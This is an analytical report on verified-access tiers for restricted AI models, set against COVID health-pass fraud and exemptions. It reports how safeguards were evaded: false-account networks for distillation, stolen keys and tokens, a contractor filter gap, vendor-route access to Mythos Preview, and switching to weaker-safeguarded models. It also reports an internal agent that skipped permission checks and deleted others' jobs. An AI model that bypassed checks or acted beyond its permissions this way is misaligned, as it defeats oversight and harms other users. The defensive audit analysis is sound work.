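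Police could catch a borrower only when somebody checked an identity card, so the number of fines is a poor measure of how common lending was. Other counts have similar problems. The Independent's *German police see surge in fake vaccine certificates* (2022) counts more than 12,000 investigations, but one investigation may involve many documents. The French insurer's first tally, reported by Le Quotidien du médecin, counted suspects.

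| Where and when | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, September 2021 | 36,000 | People suspected of benefiting from fraud | Le Quotidien du médecin |
| France, to 30 December 2021 | 192,483 | False passes recorded by police | Colombani |
| France, to 30 December 2021 | 1,919 | People fined for lending a pass | Colombani |
| France, February 2022 | Over 300,000 | False passes due for deactivation | Le Quotidien du pharmacien |
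| Germany, January 2022 | Over 12,000 | Police investigations | The Independent |
| Italy, 2021 | 120 | False passes located in one operation | Polizia Postale |
| One dark-web shop, autumn 2021 | Over 1,700 | Sales claimed by the seller | Georgoulias and colleagues |

None of these figures is an estimate of total fraud. Le Quotidien du médecin reported that the French police count rose from 110,000 to 182,000 in four days in December 2021, shortly after the minister ordered tougher checks. Forgers are unlikely to have made 72,000 passes in those four days, so most of the increase probably came from police finding or counting older cases.

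### What false passes did to coverage

If C is the share of people who appear to be vaccinated, and φ is the share of their passes that are false, true coverage is

C(1 − φ)

If 5% of passes are false, nominal coverage of 80% is really 76%. In the earlier example with an R0 of 3 and a 90% effective vaccine, this raises R from 0.84 to 0.95. The outbreak still shrinks, but more slowly. Coverage doesn't fall below the critical level of 74% until about 7.4% of passes are false.

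Detected fraud in France was much lower than 5%. By the end of 2021, about 78% of the population, or roughly 53 million people, had received a first dose, so 300,000 false passes equals about 0.6% of that number. At that rate, 80% coverage would fall only to 79.5%. Undetected fraud would reduce protection further, as would false passes concentrated among friends and relatives, because the virus could spread easily within those groups.

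False records also inflated the official vaccination figures. But 300,000 people are less than 0.5% of the French population, so the detected fraud can't account for the 8 to 13 percentage points that researchers credited to the pass.

In January 2022 France let people with false passes avoid prosecution if they got vaccinated within a set deadline (Conseil national de l'Ordre des médecins, 2022). This was sensible because vaccination removed much of the danger that the false pass had created.

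### Why one false account can do more damage

A false health pass admits one person to one place at a time, while one AI account can serve many people at once and run all night. The share of accounts that are false can therefore be a very poor guide to the share of attackers who gain access.

Suppose an access tier has 1,000 accounts, five of them false, and 200 people want to misuse it. If each false account serves one attacker, five attackers (2.5%) get in. If each serves 20, 100 attackers (50%) get in, even though still only 0.5% of the accounts are false. In the earlier residual-harm formula, the share of harm prevented would fall from 93% to 71% in the case with almost no alternative model.

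The example is invented, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several real networks of false accounts. The September report attributes the largest to Chinese AI companies, which used the accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation or to answer their own customers' requests.

| Company and period | Fraudulent accounts | Requests or exchanges | Average per account per day |
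|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |

*The averages are calculated from Anthropic's figures.*

An account that sends 850 requests a day is sending one about every 100 seconds, day and night, which no person does by hand. An account that sends six a day looks like an ordinary customer's. A network with enough accounts can therefore trade speed for a lower risk of being noticed.

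Anthropic competes with these companies and made the attributions itself. The attributions matter less here than the numbers of accounts, which Anthropic could count directly after working out which ones belonged together.

The sharing is easier to see in smaller operations. One account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer drafted an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus. A check on the account holder would have revealed nothing about any of these customers.

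Criminals also steal access from honest users. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a model on somebody's account. In one case, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks, including to break into a French retail chain. A political hacker ran another campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The thief gets free computing power, and the activity appears under the victim's name.

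**All these cases concern generally available models, not verified tiers.** Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and none of the other misuse cases involved a Mythos-class model. The figures therefore show that false and stolen accounts are plentiful, but they don't measure how often a strict identity check fails. A network that can open 5,000 ordinary accounts may struggle to get five at Anthropic's Red Team tier, where applicants must provide much more evidence.

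The lack of known cases in the verified tiers is only mildly reassuring, because those tiers are new and have few users. Some people clearly want access to restricted models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model before its release, and its follow-on campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, but it never got the model.

### Documents, selfies and hardware keys

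Requiring a photo ID and a live selfie makes it harder to open accounts in bulk, because each account needs a different face and document. But these checks only establish who was present at the time of verification. The verified person can still sell access later, and a criminal may take over the account without faking anything. Anthropic describes a group that lured people into completing a genuine identity check and then took over the verified session. The group targeted other online services, but the same weakness could affect an AI developer.

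A hardware security key protects later logins. It is a small device that a user plugs in or taps on a phone, and it holds a secret that can't leave the device, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that OpenAI's rule for individual users would start on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's current guidance gives existing users until 1 October to comply.

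Under OpenAI's rule, a login secret stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. The key must also supply signed information about its model so that OpenAI can reject unsuitable key models. A user who loses every login method has to wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, which gives the real owner time to notice an attempted theft. Anyone who loses access by turning the protections off must verify their identity again.

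This rule doesn't directly cover most users of Daybreak Red, the more dangerous tier, because organisations go through a separate onboarding process. OpenAI accepts connections to GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted model, only from internet addresses it has approved.

Even a hardware key protects only the login. After login, the website gives the browser a session token, a temporary code that saves the user from logging in again for every request. Malware on the user's computer can copy this token. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that the identity company Okta analyzed data stolen from 5,871 infected machines. Okta found 555 tokens of one common type that were probably for AI services, and another 2,937 encrypted tokens, most issued by OpenAI. Across all services, 1,843 tokens had not expired when the data appeared online.

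Restricting an account to approved internet addresses or tying each session to one device can make a stolen token useless elsewhere. Google's Chrome browser now supports tying sessions to a device. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the user's computer or if the user is selling access.

### Short-lived keys and seat limits

If a key expires seven days after it is issued, a thief can use it for at most a week, and for about three and a half days on average if thefts happen at random times. The stolen key in the ShinyHunters case worked for about three weeks. But a thief who still has malware on the victim's machine can take the next key too. Anthropic found criminals doing much the same with login sessions, collecting new ones whenever the victim reset the account.

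Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access, its lowest tier, to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the tier will no longer allow static or long-lived keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic recommends a system in which a program proves its identity through its organisation's own login service and receives brief access each time. This leaves no lasting key to steal from an old file or a public code library, but an intruder inside the organisation's network could still request access in the program's name.

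Anthropic's upper tiers are limited to 75 and 25 users, which reduces the number of accounts that could be stolen. For customers using its developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and exceeding it suspends the whole organisation's access until the number comes down. This gives managers a strong reason to remove people who have left.

Seat limits don't restrict how much each user does. At the rate of Alibaba's peak day, 25 accounts could send more than 21,000 requests a day. A developer worried about relays would need to limit requests too, but an honest security team may have good reasons to scan a lot of code quickly. The main benefit of a small tier may be that reviewers can get to know each customer's normal work.

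### Detecting misuse and withdrawing access

The French insurer found many of its false passes by looking for impossible vaccination totals. AI developers also look for anomalies. Anthropic searches for signs that accounts share a relay service. Before acting, it tries to trace them to one organisation so that it can ban the whole group. When it suspects resale or use from a country it doesn't support, it can require an identity check and ban accounts that fail.

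Monitoring works best against large, careless operations. It is harder to spot a network that sends six requests per account per day, or a thief whose requests are mixed with those of the key's real owner. A penetration tester's normal work looks much like an attack, so behaviour that would reveal a thief on an accountant's account may be routine on a verified tester's account. Monitoring also depends on keeping records, so organisations with a waiver from data retention are harder to watch.

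Once an AI developer finds a false account, a ban can take effect everywhere within minutes because the developer's own servers handle every request. Health authorities could not act as quickly against false passes. France had blacklisted only 3,600 of its 182,000 known false passes by 29 December 2021, according to Colombani, who blamed a lack of technical tools. In March 2022, eight months after the EU system began, the Commission was still finishing a way for countries to exchange lists of revoked certificates. Until that was ready, a pass that France had cancelled could still work in Spain.

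Banned users can return through other accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The operator of a separate research platform returned within days of a ban and was using new identities within weeks. Bans probably set users back more in a verified tier, where a replacement identity takes longer to build, but no developer has published figures on how often banned users return there.

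A ban may also cut off people who did nothing wrong. Georgoulias and colleagues pointed out that if a signing key leaked, cancelling it would invalidate every legitimate certificate signed with it. An AI developer faces a smaller version of this problem when a thief gets into one employee's account at a hospital or a power company. If the developer shuts out the whole organisation, the defenders lose their tools during the break-in. Anthropic advises customers to keep each level of access in its own workspace, which should make it possible to close one without closing the rest.

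## Exemption routes

Health passes and verified-user schemes both exempt some people from their checks. A government can't reasonably demand vaccination from someone whose doctor advises against it, and a developer can't study its model's dangerous answers if a filter blocks them all. An exemption weakens protection more when many people use it and when they face no other check instead.

### Recovery, tests and medical exemptions

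The most popular alternative to a vaccination certificate was a negative test. Of the 1.72 billion EU certificates that the European Commission had counted by March 2022, roughly two thirds recorded vaccinations, 30% tests and 3% recoveries. The 30% figure exaggerates how many people relied on tests, because a test certificate lasted a few days at most. Someone who went out every weekend for three months needed about 13 of them, and many other people took tests only to travel. In the Dutch survey, unvaccinated adults who were using tests to enter venues made up a little under 2% of the population, which is a better indication of regular use.

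Recovery certificates let people qualify through past infection instead of vaccination. Since infection also gave immunity, this route probably reduced protection only slightly at first. However, people who had been ill at home without an official test could not prove they had recovered. The route also rewarded people for having caught the virus, which is an odd incentive for a public health measure.

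The EU certificate had no category for medical exemptions, so there is no Europe-wide count of them. Few people needed an exemption under 3G rules, which admitted anyone who was vaccinated, recovered or tested, because those who couldn't have the vaccine could take a test. Exemptions became necessary once governments stopped accepting a negative test alone. Many German states then admitted people who had both a doctor's note and a negative test. This was sensible because exempt people still had to pass a check, and arguably a better one.

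Governments could also make the test route less attractive without closing it. Germany stopped paying for most people's tests on 11 October 2021, and France made a similar change four days later. A fee pushes people to get vaccinated, but it also means fewer infections are detected. Germany brought free tests back on 13 November as cases rose. Any effect of the fee on vaccination is hard to see, because Oliu-Barton and colleagues found no significant effect of the German pass until tests were free again and workplaces had started checking passes.

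In January 2022 France stopped accepting tests for entry to most leisure venues, but Omicron was spreading so quickly that a before-and-after comparison would reveal little. The Dutch model is more useful. It found that under Omicron, when most venues took part, admitting only vaccinated or recovered people (2G) reduced R barely more than also admitting people with a negative test (3G). Closing the test route would therefore have shut out many people for almost no benefit.

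### What happened when California closed an exemption

California's rules on school vaccines show how people can move from one exemption to another. Before 2016, parents could refuse required vaccines because of a personal belief or get a medical exemption from a doctor. The state law SB 277 then ended belief exemptions.

According to the state's kindergarten records, belief exemptions fell from 2.4% of children in the 2015–16 school year to 0.6% the next year, and then almost to zero. Medical exemptions rose from 0.2% to 0.5% in the first year and reached 0.9% by 2018–19. If all the additional medical exemptions went to children who would otherwise have had belief exemptions, they replaced roughly three in ten of the exemptions that the law abolished.

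That figure is probably an upper limit. Belief exemptions had been easier to get, so some families with a real medical reason may have used one while they could. SB 277 also gave doctors more freedom, for example to consider a family's medical history. But medical exemptions rose most in the counties where belief exemptions had been common, and there is no obvious reason why serious vaccine allergies would cluster there.

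SB 277 still seems to have raised coverage overall. The share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% to 95.6% in the law's first year and was 94.8% in 2018–19. Schools had also become stricter about admitting children who were behind on their vaccines, so the law doesn't account for the whole increase.

In 2019 California passed another law that lets the state review medical exemptions from any doctor who writes five or more in a year. Counting exemptions by the person who grants them is a good idea for AI developers too. A developer that closes a broad exemption should expect some of the people who used it to switch to a narrower one.

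### How the contractor platforms lost their filters

Anthropic planned for exemptions before it had its biological-weapons filters. In October 2024 it described a tiered system for partners, such as safety testers, who needed weaker safeguards, and the plan is still on the Responsible Scaling Policy page of Anthropic (2026). The company would compensate for the missing protection by assessing whether the partner was trustworthy and the work was beneficial. Once the filters were running, Anthropic said that it manually vetted the users it exempted from them, looking at their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. As with the German doctor's note, an extra check replaces the one that the user skips.

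A much larger group got the exemption without that vetting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed the failure, which affected the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models or rate their answers to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with them, until April 2026.

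About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or some 400,000 a day. Most could hold open-ended conversations with a model instead of just rating a fixed set of answers. Vendors outside Anthropic had vetted them, and many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated would-be weapon makers that Anthropic plans for.

The cause was a single flag that Anthropic had for internal traffic. The flag switched off blocking, and contractor traffic carried it. It also switched off logging, so nothing reached the people or systems that review suspicious conversations. The raw transcripts still existed, but nobody had a reason to look through them.

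Turning off both protections was worse than turning off either one alone. A filter that records everything without blocking anything at least gives investigators a list. In the residual-harm formula, m (the share that monitoring misses) was close to 1 for those 11 months.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, did not cover the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

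### What the later review found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message humans sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
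| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

*Figures from The Next Web; the red-teaming number and the totals read by staff follow by arithmetic.*

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use (useful for either research or building a weapon). Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

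The most reassuring fact is that staff read all 62 transcripts that had no innocent explanation on file. The contractors also had no particular reason to know that the filters were off, so someone planning an attack would have had to get the job first and then find this out by trying.

The red-teaming transcripts are less reassuring because staff only sampled them, and a malicious contractor could hide most easily in this category. Red-teamers are paid to coax dangerous answers out of a model, so a real attempt to get help with a weapon would look like ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

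A sample of 30 can't rule out very much. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts (9%) had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. A company of Anthropic's size could have read the other 348, though it would have been tedious. Even then, it might not have been able to tell which transcripts were misuse, because a reader often can't infer a red-teamer's intentions from the text.

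The review also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag. It searched the human side of each conversation, so it could miss a dangerous answer that came from a series of dull technical questions. A developer could estimate the miss rate by planting known harmful conversations among the ordinary ones and counting how many the model finds. If it found 80% of them, for instance, then for every four harmful conversations it flagged in the review, it probably missed one.

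Given the review, widespread, obvious misuse is very unlikely. The review is much weaker evidence that no single contractor learned something dangerous, and one contractor could be enough for a biological weapon. If one in 100,000 people wanted to build such a weapon (an invented rate), there would be a 39% chance of at least one such person among 50,000 contractors. Most people with bad intentions would still get nowhere near a working weapon, but 50,000 is a large number of people to exempt from a safeguard against rare individuals.

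This episode has received little outside scrutiny. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, covers a different part of the report and is based only on the report itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, could request an external review of the whole report but had not done so.

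Anthropic concluded that other, similar gaps had become more likely. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a lot of traffic before anyone notices. That seems fair, since a company that missed 400,000 unfiltered exchanges a day for 11 months could easily miss a smaller gap. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figures, which it says it did partly so that other developers would check for the same problem.

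### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

A group reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. VKTR, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, describes the group as members of a Discord channel who track down unreleased AI models. They tried several methods before one worked.

The method that worked for the group needed no sophisticated hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor. The members had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of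 our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

The August Risk Report describes an incident that sounds very similar. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no biological filters to block its answers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get the model's weights or any customer data.

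These are probably two accounts of the same event. In both, contractors used a vendor's access to reach Mythos Preview in April, and about two weeks passed between the model's announcement and the press reports. A journalist's request for comment could have been the outside tip. But Bloomberg's version involves a Discord group and a guessed location, while the Risk Report's involves a software flaw and a key. The accounts would fit together if a contractor used the key at the location the group guessed, but The Next Web's account of the key incident doesn't mention the Discord group. Without confirmation from Anthropic, it would be wrong to treat them as definitely one incident or to count them as two.

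The incident involving the key is separate from the 11-month filter gap, although both happened on the same platforms. According to thezvi, the Risk Report lists them under different headings. During the filter gap, the 50,000 contractors were using models that Anthropic had given them without the usual filters, while the contractors with the key were using a model that nobody had given them.

Anthropic reviewed the logs of the key incident and judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that work on biological weapons is unlikely, and would worry more that somebody used the access for distillation. The logs made this incident far easier to investigate than the filter gap, where Anthropic had to go back through 11 months of raw conversations.

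The incident also shows the limits of a strict approval list. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners carefully, but unapproved people reached the model through a supplier's access. The number of approved partners, about 50 at the time, was therefore a poor guide to how many people could reach the model.

### Exemptions in current programmes

A hospital or a bank may have good legal reasons to ask for the data-retention waiver in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. But the waiver makes misuse harder to spot as it happens, and it may leave Anthropic with nothing to search if it later discovers a fault in its filters. The contractor review was possible only because the transcripts still existed.

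Anthropic has tried a compromise for business customers of its Fable models, which are available outside the verified tiers. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that instead of Anthropic retaining the data, automated monitoring runs on the customer's own cloud, and some data will be analysed if there is substantial evidence of misuse. This is better than a plain waiver because it replaces the missing check with another. It may still be worse at finding networks of related accounts, since investigators have to compare many customers' activity to spot the connections.

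Some approvals, such as those for Anthropic's Defense Access tier, cover an organisation and let it decide how many people get an account. Suppose that in any year one user in 10,000 misuses their access or lets a thief take it over. The chance of at least one such case that year is about 0.25% at an organisation with 25 users and 63% at one with 10,000, even though the developer carried out one check on each organisation. This is a good reason for the seat limits on Anthropic's upper tiers, and for asking large organisations to name the teams that need access instead of switching it on for everyone.

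An approval extends even further when a verified organisation runs a service for its own customers. When an intermediary helps a small hospital, as OpenAI proposes, the hospital's staff may benefit from a restricted model without passing OpenAI's check. Little changes if the intermediary's own security experts do the work, but if it builds a website where customers type their own requests, everyone who can log in has some form of access. To the developer, an honest service of this kind could look much like the relay that passed a dozen strangers' requests through one account. Attaching a different anonymous code to each customer's requests would let the developer tell customers apart and block one without cutting off the rest.

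Customers who buy access through Google Cloud still have to pass Anthropic's admission check, but Anthropic also has to make sure that its filters and logs work on every platform. The contractors had permission to use Anthropic's models too, but the protections behind that permission failed.

Of the exempt groups, a developer is most likely to forget its employees. The Risk Report describes an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored giving an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions there told new agents to skip permission checks, and nobody was monitoring these agents either. Anthropic noticed only when an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of this kind and is building controls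 to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It has also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

### How to audit the exemptions

The following procedure is inferred from these cases and is not an established standard. It would suit a developer or an outside reviewer with access to the developer's systems.

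1. **List every route.** Policy documents are a bad place to start, because nobody had written down that 50,000 contractors were exempt. Search the software for every setting that weakens a filter or turns off a log, and ask who can use it. Then compare the total number of requests with the number that passed through the filters. Approved exemptions should account for the whole difference. On the contractor platforms, this comparison would have left about 400,000 requests a day to explain.

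2. **Count the people on each route.** One contract, account or API key can serve thousands of people, so ask vendors and intermediaries how many individuals can reach the model through them. Count exemptions by the employee who approved them as well, as California does with doctors. If one manager has granted half the waivers, a colleague should look at them.

3. **Check that the logs work.** Send a harmless test message that the filters should catch through every route. Confirm that the system blocks it, or that it appears in a log if the route is exempt from blocking. Repeat the test after each new model or software update. Someone should also read a random sample of ordinary traffic from each route, because a rule that never looks at certain traffic gives an attacker somewhere safe to work.

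4. **Give each route an owner.** This should be a named person who can close the route and who has to explain why it is still open. It shouldn't be someone whose own project depends on it. For a vendor's access, the owner also needs to know when contractors leave. Dempsey (2026), in *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*, includes advice from the security specialist Jeff Brown to treat keys, web addresses and departing contractors in AI vendors' systems as strictly as a company's main login system.

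5. **Set an expiry date.** When the date passes, the filters and logs should come back on unless the owner renews the exemption. The owner needs a warning well in advance, since a hospital in the middle of a cyberattack shouldn't lose its tools because somebody forgot a form. A 30-day limit on the contractor setting would have forced someone to justify it about 11 times.

A developer with many exemptions should first tighten those that give many users a dangerous capability without logging. Adding logging is usually the easiest fix, because even a red-teamer who needs a model without filters rarely needs one without logs. If a customer can't accept logging, the developer can limit the number of users or withhold the most dangerous capabilities. If it can't do either, it should probably refuse the exemption.

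## Models available without the check

Even if a developer removes every exemption from its own programme, someone who fails its check can take the same request to a model available without an identity check. Health passes had a similar gap, because a person turned away from a bar could still invite friends home.

### Where people went without a pass

The pandemic evidence is indirect. In the Dutch survey, the 40% who would have met people elsewhere under 2G were predicting their own behaviour. The leaked British assessment was also a forecast. Melo and colleagues suggested that New Yorkers could eat in the next town, but did not test this. None of these sources counted how many people actually met in private homes or crossed a border instead.

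Even modest displacement could matter, because people may end up somewhere riskier. Prosser and colleagues used an attack rate of 3.05% for casual contacts and 11.69% for social gatherings. At those rates, avoiding 100 casual contacts with infectious people prevents about three infections, but if 26 of those contacts took place at social gatherings instead, they would cause about as many. Moving a group from a crowded bar to somebody's home would make less difference, because the bar probably resembles a social gathering already.

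Switching AI models is much easier than moving a party. It takes a few minutes, and the substitute may be nearly as good.

### Why Zhipu's staff changed models

The most direct observation of displacement in AI comes from Anthropic and concerns Zhipu, the Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of leading American models. Its researchers turned public records of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, then set out to collect a stronger model's solutions.

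They first tried Anthropic's Fable, but its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The other company's model solved the challenges, while Opus 4.6 mainly graded the answers.

Filters, not identity checks, caused this switch. Zhipu had already used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's rules about who may use Claude. The episode is good evidence that a determined, well-funded user will compare safeguards and pick the weakest, but much poorer evidence about what an ordinary applicant does after failing an ID check. Anthropic is also the only source, and its account makes its newest filters look good.

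Switching may have been only a small setback for Zhipu. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's filters may have lowered its score. Zhipu also trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise in controlled environments, so it is hard to tell how much the copied answers contributed. Either way, Fable's filters did not prevent Zhipu from releasing a strong hacking model with open weights.

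Anthropic found that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' coding requests to Claude. A user who left Claude for DeepSeek could therefore have encountered Claude's filters again without knowing it.

### Attackers who needed nobody's permission

Some attackers may never apply for verified access. A hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike investigated, and its *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a targeted campaign that ended in stolen data.

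*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) has the most detailed list of tools. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that runs penetration tests by itself, along with the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. At least five lenders were attacked, and customers' personal information leaked. GLM-5.3 had been available to download for only about a month.

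AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) also names Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. That is weak evidence that a Claude model took part, because Claude Code can run other companies' models, and Lee says the three models worked in separate Claude Code sessions. With so many tools in use, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

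In Moon (2026), *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, a CrowdStrike executive puts much of the blame on the victims' defences. If that is right, a patient attacker might have got in with a weaker model, and a check on the best models would have made little difference.

When a model runs on an attacker's own computer, no company can refuse a request, keep a log or ban the account. Genians, a South Korean security company, found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used language models in this way. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) lists the uses as automating attacks, analysing stolen data and improving phishing messages.

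Criminals also replace lost tools quickly. AhnLab, another South Korean security company, notes that a hacking chatbot called Evil-GPT appeared on a criminal forum the day after a similar one, WormGPT, shut down. AhnLab's timeline doesn't show how many WormGPT customers switched to Evil-GPT. Many such products are commercial models or uncensored open-weight models under another name.

### How long a gate keeps its lead

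Limiting a model to verified users gives trusted defenders a head start, which lasts from the day they get the model until an equally capable one is available without a check. Researchers estimate its length by taking an open-weight model, finding the first closed model that reached the same score, and counting the days between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index of general ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days older. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap at launch varied a good deal among other flagship releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

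Other general estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can finish.

For hacking, the best-documented tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also gave the models a simulated company network and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has fewer of these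 networks and they contain no active defenders.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's hacking index.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 2026 | General ability | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
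| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |

The hacking gap therefore looks longer than Raschka's figure, though AISI found that it had been 6–10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. Public tests may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8–10 months on private tests but only 4–6 on public ones, possibly because answers to public tests end up in training data.

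The number of months by which open models trail closed ones doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its earlier results can't predict how soon open models will make the same jump. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

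### How long the Mythos gate lasted

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards. During that time it would run its own access tier, giving selected security partners early access. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, anyone could download the model from about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April.

Whether GLM-5.3 ended the lead depends on how close it is to Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) treat GLM-5.3 as having the same kind of skill as Mythos Preview because it can build a complete exploit without human help. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude.

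Barry's estimate points to a longer lead. Counting six to seven months back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Tests by the security company Irregular are also less alarming. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but it still trailed the leaders. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a rival's free model. **A lead of about five months is therefore a fair estimate for basic exploit-building, and the lead may be longer for Mythos Preview's full ability.**

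Leaving cyberattack material out of an open-weight model's training data might not make the model much worse at hacking, because hacking relies heavily on general skill at reading and writing code. Similarly, Anthropic found in its research on distillation that a model trained on another model's conversations can gain dangerous abilities even when those conversations hardly mention them.

Price also affects how useful a substitute is. AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs can partly make up for a model's weaker ability, which raises u in the residual-harm formula.

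### Biology

These figures don't apply to biology, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment written for governments, finds that many capable biological AI tools are already openly available. Checking the users of a closed model doesn't delay access to help with work that those tools can do.

The check may still hold back beginners. A program that designs proteins is most useful to someone who already knows what to do with the result, whereas a general model can guide a novice through each step. Anthropic built its biological filters with novices and known weapons in mind, and allowed most of the toxin research it later examined. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins and a system for optimising them. The stated aim was new painkillers, but the same system could have produced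 harmful compounds.

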